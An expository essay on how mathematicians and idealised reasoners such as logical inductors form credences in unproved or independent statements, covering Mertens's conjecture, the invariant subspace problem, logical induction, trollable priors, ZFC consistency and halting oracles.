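The kind of chance estimate behind Dyson's conjecture would have given reason to doubt Mertens's. About 61% of whole numbers have no square factor. If a fair coin decided each of their scores, M(x) would typically be about 0.78√x in size and would lie outside Mertens's limits about a fifth of the time. The actual totals vary much less, and from a few hundred up to 10<sup>16</sup> they never exceed 0.6√x in size. Someone who knew both facts might reasonably have trusted the data over the coin model and believed the conjecture, which is false.

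The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a weaker limit on M(x), namely that for any exponent above 1/2, |M(x)| eventually stays below that power of x. A sum of coin flips would almost certainly obey this limit, so the same coin model supports the hypothesis. Mertens's conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, but its failure did not disprove the hypothesis.

Farmer makes a related point about calculations of the zeta function. Small fixed biases dominate these calculations because the variation that matters grows so slowly that it is still tiny at any height a computer can reach. The trillions of checked zeros could have been as misleading as the data on π(x) and li(x). The hypothesis turned out to be true, but that does not make the checked zeros any stronger as evidence.

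### The invariant subspace problem

A computer search could not have settled what to expect about the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into another. A subspace is invariant under an operator if the operator never moves a vector out of it. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator has an eigenvector, a vector that it only rescales, and the line through that vector is invariant.

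The problem is whether this also holds in infinitely many dimensions. The standard setting is a Hilbert space whose vectors are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The operator must be bounded, meaning it stretches lengths by at most a fixed factor. The subspace must contain its limit points, and it can't be only the zero vector or the whole space.

The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample credited to an internal Claude model. The site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof for *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and three separate proof checkers accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces. This matters because the counterexamples Per Enflo and Charles Read had found in the 1970s and 1980s were in some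 Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but there need not be angles between them.

Specialists had been divided over whether the extra structure of a Hilbert space would make a difference. Several theorems suggested that it would. Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved in 1954 that every compact operator (roughly, one that can be approximated by finite-dimensional operators) has an invariant subspace. In 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended this to every operator that commutes with a nonzero compact one. The Banach space counterexamples suggested the opposite. Enflo, who had built one of them, nevertheless posted an argument in 2023 that the answer for Hilbert spaces is yes, and Charles Neville posted another the same year. The new counterexample means that both arguments contain a mistake.

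The positive theorems were weaker evidence than they seemed. Mathematicians had proved them for operators with some special property that made a proof possible, and one would expect to find a counterexample among operators with none of these properties.

### Polls and forecasts

For most conjectures, the only record of earlier opinion is what a few people happened to write down, but the computer scientist William Gasarch polled colleagues in 2002, 2012 and 2019 about whether P = NP. The share who thought P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 83% to 88%.

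Much of the rise in support for P ≠ NP between 2002 and 2019 comes from people who had not picked a side. Of the 100 people who answered in 2002, 61 said that P ≠ NP, 9 said that P = NP, 22 had no opinion and 4 thought the question was independent. Among those who picked one of the two answers, 87% already chose P ≠ NP, almost the same share as in 2019. Of the respondents whom Gasarch counted as experts, 99% chose P ≠ NP in 2019.

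Such polls are hard to score even after the question is settled, because someone with a credence of 60% gives the same vote as someone with a credence of 99.9%. The respondents have also read the same papers and talked to each other, so a hundred votes may carry much less information than a hundred independent judgments.

Forecasts about conjectures often concern when they will be settled rather than whether they are true. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Mathematicians as a group were right that the hypothesis was true, but these forecasters were off by about nine years, so skill at one of these tasks need not carry over to the other.

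AI could make the record much larger. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. The most useful figure would be how often such problems turn out as their proposers expected, but the available counts measure other things. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that, of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, 14 were already in earlier papers. This count shows how many solutions were new, but not how many conjectures were proved and how many were refuted.

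Anyone compiling the missing figure would have to record each proposer's expectation before looking at the answer, and leave out problems posed without an expected answer. They would also have to check what each proof establishes. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

### Questions that never enter the record

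Even a complete record would leave out the conjectures that nobody has settled. Suppose mathematicians' firm beliefs are right 95% of the time about questions that someone eventually settles, but only half the time about questions that nobody ever will. The record will show 95%, just as it would if they were right 95% of the time about both. A mistaken belief about a sentence undecidable in ZFC will never count against the method that produced it, unless mathematicians accept a stronger system that settles the sentence.

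Undecidability is less of a worry for universal claims, because a universal claim like Goldbach's conjecture must be true if it is undecidable in Peano arithmetic. All three failed patterns were universal claims, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one. The danger is a false claim whose first counterexample is too large to find. Without Littlewood's theorem or something like it, π(x) < li(x) would still look like one of the best-confirmed patterns in mathematics.

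The settled questions are also an unrepresentative sample. A guess that fails quickly rarely gets a name, so the conjectures people remember have already survived some testing. But textbooks retell the most spectacular failures, which can make numerical evidence look less reliable than it usually is. Mathematicians also tend to settle the questions their methods can reach. Yudkowsky noted that one could earlier ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, and argued that the Riemann hypothesis had put an end to that question.

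Hard problems are especially valuable in the record because they are more like the ones that remain open. People were still asking whether the Riemann hypothesis could be proved at all only months before the proof. If beliefs about problems that stayed open for a century had been wrong much more often than beliefs about problems that were settled quickly, that would be a reason to put less trust in beliefs about problems that are never settled. A handful of famous cases is too few to show whether this is so.

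The record can still limit how confident anyone should be. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next case a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. A hundred correct beliefs in a row would therefore support a credence of about 99%. Supporting 99.999%, the figure suggested for Dyson's conjecture, would take about 100,000 in a row, all independent and similar to the case at hand. Number theory has no such collection, so anyone that confident is relying on an argument about the particular conjecture.

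A long run of confirmations deserves little weight if a known bias could produce it and the effect that would break the pattern grows very slowly, but more if a failure should have shown up in the range already checked. The Davenport–Heilbronn function, for example, would have failed such a check after a few dozen zeros. The continuum hypothesis has no comparable range to check, and few similar questions, if any, have answers that mathematicians agree on.

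## A logical inductor facing a sentence it can never settle

The record of settled conjectures is a poor guide to sentences that nobody can ever settle. Another approach is to design a reasoner with good mathematical habits, prove what those habits guarantee, and examine what it believes about such a sentence. This is possible with the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, which assigns a credence to every sentence of a formal language and revises its credences day by day.

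### Credences as prices

The reasoner starts with a set of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic, and a slow theorem-prover that adds a finite number of theorems to a list each day. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner needs a credence in each theorem long before the prover lists it.

The reasoner expresses these credences as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents means a credence of 75%. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at that price, whichever the customer wants.

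The customers, called traders, are programs that read the prices up to and including today's and order shares in any sentences. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader doesn't need to interpret the sentences it trades. If φ is cheaper than "not not φ", it can profit by buying φ and selling "not not φ", without determining whether φ is true.

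A share in an unsettled sentence has not paid anything yet, so Garrabrant and colleagues value it in every "world" (an assignment of true or false to all sentences) that the theorems listed so far do not rule out. The share is worth a dollar in worlds where its sentence is true and nothing in the others. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, across every day and every world still open on that day, stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

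Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover lists the sentence on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From then on, each share is certain to pay $1, and every further purchase earns 50 cents. The trader's gains have no limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

The rule also constrains the prices of sentences that the prover will never list. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the prover lists "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every open world, although nobody will ever know which sentence is true. A trader could exploit a market that kept offering these prices, so the prices of independent sentences must become consistent with one another. In the limit they obey all the laws of probability.

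Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that credences of this kind are a probability distribution over models of the axioms, the structures in which the axioms hold. If the price of φ converges to 70 cents, the models in which φ is true have 70% of the total probability. Nothing in the distribution marks any one model as the real one.

### How to compute the prices

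Traders respond to today's prices, but those prices have to be set with the traders' responses in mind. This circularity can make it impossible to set a price. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more will trade at every possible price.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously as the prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

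Their algorithm goes through every pairing of a program with a time limit and stops any program that runs over its limit, which produces a list that contains every efficient trader. The kth trader on the list joins the market on day k. It enters as many copies, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm scales down each copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any open world. The algorithm then combines all the copies into one trader by adding up their orders, with a weight of 1/2<sup>k+b</sup> on the copy of trader k that has a budget of b dollars. The combined trader can never lose more than $2.

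We still need prices that this combined trader cannot profit from. Suppose we adjust a set of prices by raising the price of each share the trader buys at those prices and lowering the price of each share it sells, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those unchanged prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it makes no profit in any world.

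The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough to these ideal prices that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars on day n. The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would eventually push the combined trader's gains above any limit, since the other copies together can lose at most $2. The $1 limit rules this out, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

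### Remote digits of pi

A logical inductor often assigns high probability to theorems long before the prover reaches them. Suppose an efficient program lists one theorem a day, and the proofs get longer so fast that the prover falls ever further behind. The price of a share in the nth theorem on day n still approaches a dollar. If it kept dropping to 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims, often made without proof, after enough of the claims had been verified.

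The digits of pi have no such pattern to learn. Let the nth sentence be "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in decimal. The sentence is short, and the prover will eventually settle it, but long after day n.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if these digits look random to the traders, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. Here, "look random" means that whenever an efficient rule picks out an endless series of positions, 7s make up a tenth of the digits at those positions in the long run. This must hold even for rules that use the market's own prices.

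To see why the price approaches 10 cents, suppose it repeatedly fell to 8 cents. A trader could buy at those times, never holding more than one unsettled share to limit its risk. A tenth of its shares would pay a dollar, so it would receive an average of 10 cents per share for shares that cost 8 cents. Its profits would grow without limit, which is impossible in a logical inductor. If the price were repeatedly too high, a trader could profit by selling.

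The result depends on the assumption about pi. Yuan pointed out in 2016 that it was a wide open problem whether the ten digits even occur equally often in the long run. But if the assumption is wrong in a way that an efficient trader can use, the market will learn the better pattern instead, because each of these sentences eventually pays a dollar or becomes worthless, and traders gain or lose money depending on how well they predict the digits.

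### The trader who buys at a half, a quarter, an eighth

When φ is independent of the axioms, the prover never lists φ or its negation, but the price of φ must still converge. If it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, earning 20 cents each time without waiting for a proof.

The price also cannot settle at zero. Suppose a trader starts with a dollar. When the price of φ falls below 50 cents, it spends 50 cents on one share. When the price falls below 25 cents, it spends 25 cents on a second share, then 12.5 cents on a third, and so on. After k purchases, the trader has spent 1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup> dollars and holds k shares.

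The axioms don't refute φ, so there is always an open world in which φ is true and the k shares are worth k dollars. If the price sank towards zero, k would grow without limit while the trader could never lose more than its dollar, which would count as exploitation. A trader that bought the negation of φ in the same way would keep the price of φ from rising to a dollar. The limiting credence in an independent sentence therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1, a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. One such sentence is the statement that the axioms are consistent.

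This trader never receives a payout. It gains only in worlds that the prover has not ruled out, which greatly limits what such traders can enforce. Suppose the price of φ drifts down and settles at 1 cent. The trader buys six shares, the last at just over 1.5 cents, and then buys no more because the price never falls below 0.78 cents. It can gain at most about $5, so it does not exploit the market.

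A bolder trader might buy a share every day at 1 cent. It would gain 99 cents a day in the worlds where φ is true, but in the open worlds where φ is false it would lose a cent a day without limit. The rule allows only limited risk, so this trader doesn't exploit the market either. These traders can't exploit a price stuck at 1 cent for an independent sentence, whether the sentence is true or false.

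### Bounds that leave the credence open

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a more precise version of non-dogmatism, which they call the Occam bounds. For every logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that the limiting price of any independent sentence φ satisfies

C × 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup> ≤ limiting price of φ ≤ 1 − C × 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>.

Here κ(φ) measures the complexity of φ, roughly as the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. The simpler the sentence, the further its probability must stay from 0 and 1.

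This leaves an enormous range. Suppose the shortest program for φ takes 100 bits and C is as large as 1. The limiting credence can then lie between about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> and 1 minus that amount. The theorem guarantees only that C is positive, so the range may be wider still.

Some independent sentences are certain to end up with extreme credences. If we add ten new symbols to the language, each standing for a sentence that the axioms never mention, the ten sentences can be true or false in 1,024 combinations. The limiting prices of these combinations add up to a dollar, so at least one must be below a tenth of a cent. The inductor ends up more than 99.9% sure that this combination is false, although the axioms do not refute it. This confidence is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to be sure that a particular lottery ticket will lose.

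But the criterion doesn't determine which combinations get the low prices. With n new symbols there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. The one in which all n sentences are true is very simple to describe, so when n is large the Occam bounds keep its price well above 1/2<sup>n</sup>, and some other combination must have a price below 1/2<sup>n</sup>. Exchanging each symbol with its negation wherever these two combinations differ produces a new market in which their prices are swapped. The new market is also a logical inductor, because any trader that exploited it would correspond to an equally efficient trader that exploited the old one. Two logical inductors with the same axioms can therefore disagree forever about the same independent sentence.

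### Confidence that no payout tests

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems showing that a logical inductor's credences are unbiased. They measure bias over a series of sentences that an efficient program can list. Each sentence scores 1 if the axioms prove it and 0 if they do not, and the bias is the average of each sentence's price on its day minus its score. If this average converges, it converges to zero. The same holds for any infinite selection from the series that a trader could make, such as the sentences priced near 80 cents. So if the fraction of those sentences that the axioms prove converges, it converges to a value near 80%.

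Even a sensible reasoner's average bias need not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series in which one remote digit of pi determines the truth of one sentence, the next digit determines the truth of ten, the next a hundred and the next a thousand. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give every sentence 50%. But if the thousand sentences are all true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. After the next ten thousand, at least 90% may be false. Here the theorem guarantees only that the average bias repeatedly returns close to zero. A stronger theorem guarantees that it converges to zero if an efficient program can compute whether each selected sentence is true before the inductor prices the next one.

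Both theorems cover only decidable sentences, those that the axioms either prove or refute. They can't be extended to independent sentences using the same score. If φ is independent, the axioms prove neither φ nor its negation, so both score 0, but their prices must add up to about a dollar. Whether the inductor prices them at 70 and 30 cents or at 99 and 1, its average price is 50 cents and the average score is 0. By this measure, every reasoner who obeys the laws of probability is equally biased about independent sentences.

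A logical inductor may thus be highly confident of an independent sentence without any theorem showing that the confidence is justified. The theorems show that its credences in independent sentences eventually become consistent with one another and avoid absolute certainty. They show much more about decidable sentences, for which the credences come to match the truth as well as any efficient method allows.

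A trader that has made money on decidable sentences has more to spend on φ, so the price of φ partly reflects the views of traders with a good record. But two traders could place the same orders on every decidable sentence, while one also buys φ whenever it costs less than 90 cents and the other sells φ whenever it costs more than 10 cents. They receive the same payouts, so we can't tell from their records which is right about φ. Any difference in their influence must come from something else, such as the money each started with. The algorithm gives more weight to traders earlier in its list, and whoever writes the list can put either one first.

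In a logical inductor, spurious generalization would look like a trader applying a rule from decidable sentences to φ, with no later loss to expose the mistake.

In the discussion below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield complained that the theory has little to offer on what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. Experts had no settled view of it until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture. The evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, yet it convinced most of them that both were true. (Grigori Perelman later proved both.)

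Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that if mathematicians make their creative leaps by some efficient procedure, some trader uses that procedure too, so the market's prices must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgments. Another participant, Mike Shulman, doubted that many real analogies could take the form the theorems need, two efficiently listed series of sentences that match one for one. Benson-Tilsen's reply is a good argument about decidable conjectures, at least in the very long run, but it doesn't extend to independent sentences. Even if some people have insight into whether φ is true, a trader that shares it will never earn anything from it.

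### Today's price and tomorrow's axioms

The theorems about limits also don't constrain the price on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. If we set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from finitely many bad days. So a logical inductor may give an independent sentence an unreasonable price tomorrow, provided that it eventually recovers.

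There is also no way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence, a deadline after which its price would stay above 99 cents if the sentence were a theorem, and similar deadlines for 99.9 cents and so on. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price after each deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the search ends with a proof. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below a dollar, so we eventually see a price below one of the thresholds after its deadline. But no program can tell, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

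A price that has stayed near 60 cents for a million days may therefore belong to an independent sentence, or to a theorem whose price has yet to rise. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and offer it as an ideal to compare practical methods with. The framework still has this role. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, presents logical induction as one answer to the question of how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. The question comes up there because of programs that decide how to treat each other by searching for proofs. When such a search has a time limit, its result shows only whether a proof was found in that time.

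A person who wants a definite answer about an independent sentence can adopt it as an axiom. The equivalent in a logical inductor is to condition prices on that sentence, ψ. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because early prices may not yet reflect the meaning of "and". For example, "φ and ψ" might be priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, giving a conditional probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices given ψ still form a logical inductor for the old axioms together with ψ.

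If φ is independent, this works equally well for φ and for its negation. One resulting inductor becomes certain of φ and the other of its negation. Each keeps all the original's guarantees, relative to its own axioms. Someone who has adopted φ can't cite the quality of the resulting inductor's reasoning as evidence for φ, because an inductor that had adopted the negation would reason just as well by the same standard.

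### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

Logical inductors respond to new theorems differently from a textbook Bayesian, who starts with a single probability distribution, called a prior, and conditions it on each new fact. Abram Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that if the prior is computable, a teacher can move the beliefs of someone who conditions on theorems almost anywhere without ever lying.

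Intuitively, a surprising consequence counts against a claim. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice, one of the axioms of ZFC, to prove that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that learning this may lower a person's belief in the axiom. A teacher who picks only such consequences can keep lowering it.

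Demski credits the simplest version of the argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It concerns a reasoner whose credences are computable, respect the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", and never give a theorem zero probability. Suppose the reasoner is unsure of a sentence φ. The teacher looks for a theorem ψ of Peano arithmetic that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely given φ.

Supposing φ, the reasoner must give some theorem a credence of 50% or less, or some refutable sentence a credence of 50% or more. Otherwise, a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by calculating the reasoner's credences, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

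The teacher now shows the reasoner a proof of "if φ, then ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is. It rules out the cases where φ is true and ψ is false, which made up at least half of the reasoner's probability for φ, and no cases where φ is false. The odds of φ therefore fall by at least half. A credence of 50% drops to 33% or less after one such theorem, to 20% or less after two, and to about 0.1% or less after ten. The teacher can raise the credence in the same way with theorems of the form "if not φ, then ψ", and can keep pushing it up and down as long as φ remains unsettled.

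Demski had hoped to avoid this by having the reasoner condition on the fact that a sentence is provable instead of on the sentence itself, but showed that a teacher can still manipulate many credences. The problem extends beyond independent sentences, because a teacher can also make the reasoner almost certain of a sentence that somebody later refutes. It can also arise without a malicious teacher, and Demski was more worried that reasoners might mislead themselves through their choice of which proofs to look at.

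The convergence theorem for logical inductors rules out endless swings of this kind, whatever order the prover lists its theorems in, because a trader could profit from them. The theorem still allows many swings before the price settles. Researchers continue to study the limits of computable methods for assigning such credences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), for example, presents limitative results for computable inductive logics.

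### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Someone who heard about Demski's result remarked that the reasoner ignores where its information comes from. If a person shows you red balls from a ball pit, your conclusion about the other balls should depend on whether that person picked them at random or was looking for red ones. Demski reports in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes the source into account in a simple way.

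Eisenstat's reasoner imagines a random process that announces true sentences one after another. The process draws each sentence from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence positive probability. If a draw contradicts the earlier announcements by elementary logic, the process draws again. The reasoner's credence in φ is the probability that the process eventually announces φ.

When somebody proves a theorem, the reasoner conditions on that theorem being the next announcement, not merely on its being true. As long as φ is unsettled, the probability that φ is the next announcement is at least μ(φ), so the credence in φ can never fall below μ(φ). For the same reason, it can never rise above 1 − μ(not φ). If μ gives φ and its negation 1% each, no selection of theorems can push the credence below 1% or above 99%.

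Eisenstat also proved that the credences converge, and that for a given μ their limits depend only on which sentences are eventually announced. A teacher who eventually shows the reasoner every theorem therefore cannot change the limits by choosing the order. But if φ is independent, the limit of its credence also depends on μ, which the reasoner chose before seeing any proofs.

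## Claims that finite checking cannot confirm: consistency and a supposed halting oracle

Some independent sentences have a definite answer. ZFC is consistent, for example, exactly when one particular machine never stops. Even for such sentences, the credences of a logical inductor or of Eisenstat's reasoner can settle on almost any value.

### A machine that searches for a contradiction

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. The table has a row for each "state" the machine can be in, so the number of states roughly measures the machine's complexity. One can build a machine that goes through every derivation from the axioms of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and halts only if it reaches a derivation of 0 = 1. Gödel proved that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so this machine halts if and only if ZFC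 is inconsistent.

In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a 7,910-state machine that presumably never halts, although nobody can prove this from ZFC if ZFC is consistent. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had one with 432 states, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four smaller ones from October 2026, three made with the help of ChatGPT or Claude. The smallest, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states.

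Other universal claims correspond to machines in the same way. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), 25 states are enough for a machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and 15 are enough for Erdős's conjecture about the base-3 digits of powers of two. Mathematicians have determined whether each machine with up to five states halts. So the smallest machine for which ZFC can prove neither that it halts nor that it runs forever has between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that 20 are enough.

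The nth busy beaver number is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes before it stops. If we knew the 215th, we could in principle run Reshetnikov's machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt, and ZFC would be consistent. So if ZFC could prove the value of this number, it could also prove its own consistency. As Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, any fixed set of axioms can settle only finitely many busy beaver numbers, although each is a well-defined whole number.

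Running the machine would give almost no evidence, because with an alphabet of ten symbols there are already a billion billion strings of 18 symbols, and no interesting derivation is that short.

Translating the question into physics does not make its answer easier to observe. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) turns a machine of this kind into a set of square tiles that can cover the whole plane only if the machine never halts, and then into forces between neighbouring particles on an infinite grid. If ZFC is consistent, some state of the particles minimises the energy of every force at once, but nobody can prove from ZFC that such a state exists. An experiment on a finite patch of the grid would not settle the question.

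### Reasons to trust the axioms

Mathematicians have used the axioms of ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. How strongly this supports ZFC's consistency depends on how soon a contradiction would have turned up. Gottlob Frege published a system for arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Alonzo Church's system of 1932 lasted three years, W. V. Quine's of 1940 lasted two, and Per Martin-Löf's first type theory of 1971 lasted about one. The designers of these systems were outstanding logicians, so expertise doesn't guarantee consistency. But each contradiction came to light within a decade, even though far fewer people worked with these systems than with ZFC.

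The comparison is incomplete because the list would not include a system whose shortest contradiction fills a million pages. Most mathematics also uses only a small part of ZFC. A century of work in geometry and number theory has hardly tested the axiom of replacement, which set theorists use to build very large sets.

Another argument for consistency starts from what the axioms describe. The axioms of Peano arithmetic seem true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. Since 0 = 1 is false, nobody can derive it. This argument covers derivations of every length and does not rest on past experience. But it assumes that the natural numbers are a definite structure and that the axioms are true of it. For ZFC, the corresponding structure is a hierarchy of sets built in stages. Each stage collects all possible sets of things from earlier stages,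 and more stages follow every infinite series of stages. This hierarchy is much less clear to us than the natural numbers, so the argument supports the consistency of ZFC less than that of Peano arithmetic.

Mathematicians can also prove a system consistent formally, but only by using assumptions from outside it. They can prove in ZFC that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and they can prove that ZFC is consistent by adding a suitable large cardinal axiom, the assumption that a certain enormous infinite set exists. Such proofs can't reassure a doubter. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, ZFC would be too, because it includes all of Peano arithmetic. Every statement is provable in an inconsistent system, so ZFC would contain a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent either way.

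Gentzen's proof is more informative because its assumptions do not include all of Peano arithmetic. He assigned each derivation an ordinal, a kind of infinite number, and gave a mechanical procedure for turning any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in Peano arithmetic would therefore produce an endless descent through these ordinals. The usual proof of Goodstein's theorem, that certain sequences always reach zero, assumes that no such descent exists. Anyone who accepts that proof already accepts Gentzen's main assumption.

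These arguments support high credence, but not certainty. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine could establish. Aaronson replies that mathematicians are not absolutely certain that their systems are consistent, any more than machines would be.

Aaronson also points out that axioms can be consistent and still give wrong answers about machines. If ZFC is consistent, we can add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" without producing a contradiction, because nobody can refute that axiom from ZFC. We can then prove in the new theory that the 215-state machine halts, although it would run forever. A logical inductor conditioned on this axiom would be wrong about whether the machine halts while still meeting the trading criterion.

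### Nelson's doubts about arithmetic

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, doubted even Peano arithmetic. He objected to induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Induction is meant to capture the idea that the natural numbers are whatever we can reach by counting up from 0. But the property may itself refer to all the natural numbers, so Nelson thought the principle was circular. His main example was exponentiation. Nobody could count to 2<sup>1000</sup>, and we rely on induction when we conclude that counting would eventually get there. Nelson could justify addition and multiplication from much weaker assumptions, but the same method fails for exponentiation.

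In September 2011 Nelson announced that he had derived a contradiction in arithmetic. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk each found a mistake within days, and Nelson withdrew the claim. His failure is better evidence of consistency than most of the century's ordinary mathematics, because he was an able mathematician who spent years looking for a contradiction where he thought one was most likely. But it is evidence only about contradictions that a person could find. His philosophical objection doesn't depend on finding a contradiction. If the natural numbers are not a definite structure, we can't argue that the axioms are consistent because they describe that structure, even if the axioms are in fact consistent.

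### Certain about every length but not about all lengths

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for every n it proves the sentence "no derivation of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has fewer than n symbols", because a finite search would settle the question. A program can easily list these sentences, so a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic learns to assign them probabilities near 1 long before anyone could finish the searches. But the general statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent is independent of its axioms, so by the non-dogmatism theorem the inductor's probability for that statement converges to a value below 1.

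Suppose this price settles at 90 cents. The inductor then assigns a probability of 10% to there being a contradiction, but in the limit it assigns 0% to there being a contradiction of any given length. The 10% belongs to models of the axioms that contain extra "nonstandard" numbers, which come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In these models, one of the extra numbers codes a "derivation" of 0 = 1, but it does not correspond to any derivation that a person or machine could write down.

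This remaining doubt can affect the inductor's beliefs about itself. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, considers an inductor that sets every price to zero forever if the prover finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If there is no contradiction, this never happens, and the price of a trivial truth such as "1 = 1" approaches a dollar. But the inductor's estimate of the eventual price is an average of a dollar, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and zero, if it isn't, weighted by its credence in each case. With a 90% credence in consistency, it expects its eventual credence in "1 = 1" to be 90%. Garrabrant asks whether some other design would avoid this mismatch.

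### The aliens' box

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program, whether it will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that aliens contact Earth and claim that some laws of physics are not computable. They offer to sell sealed boxes that they say solve the halting problem, at one query an hour, and provide a free sample. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no errors. Dai expects that many people would by then be ready to believe the aliens and buy a box.

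Running programs can never show that the box's answer "halts" was wrong, because a program that is still running after a million years may still halt later. It can show that the answer "never halts" was wrong, if the program halts. Part of the aliens' claim is that for every program that gets the answer "halts", there is a step at which it halts. This is a Pi-2 claim, so finite checking cannot settle it.

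No test, however clever, can distinguish a true halting oracle from an ordinary computer that gives correct answers up to some enormous limit and wrong ones beyond it. Any test is a finite procedure, and a computer with enough time and memory could work out beforehand which answers would pass. Someone might still trust the box enough to ask it about the 215-state machine, and would then have an answer about the consistency of ZFC that nobody could check.

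In Dai's story, an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it attributes the box's perfect record to chance. Dai takes this as a sign that the AI's formal theory of induction does not fully capture what people mean by learning from experience.

### Solomonoff's prior

The theory comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a prior that favours simple patterns in data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a clear account of it. Write the data as a string of zeros and ones, and choose a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. The weight of a string b is

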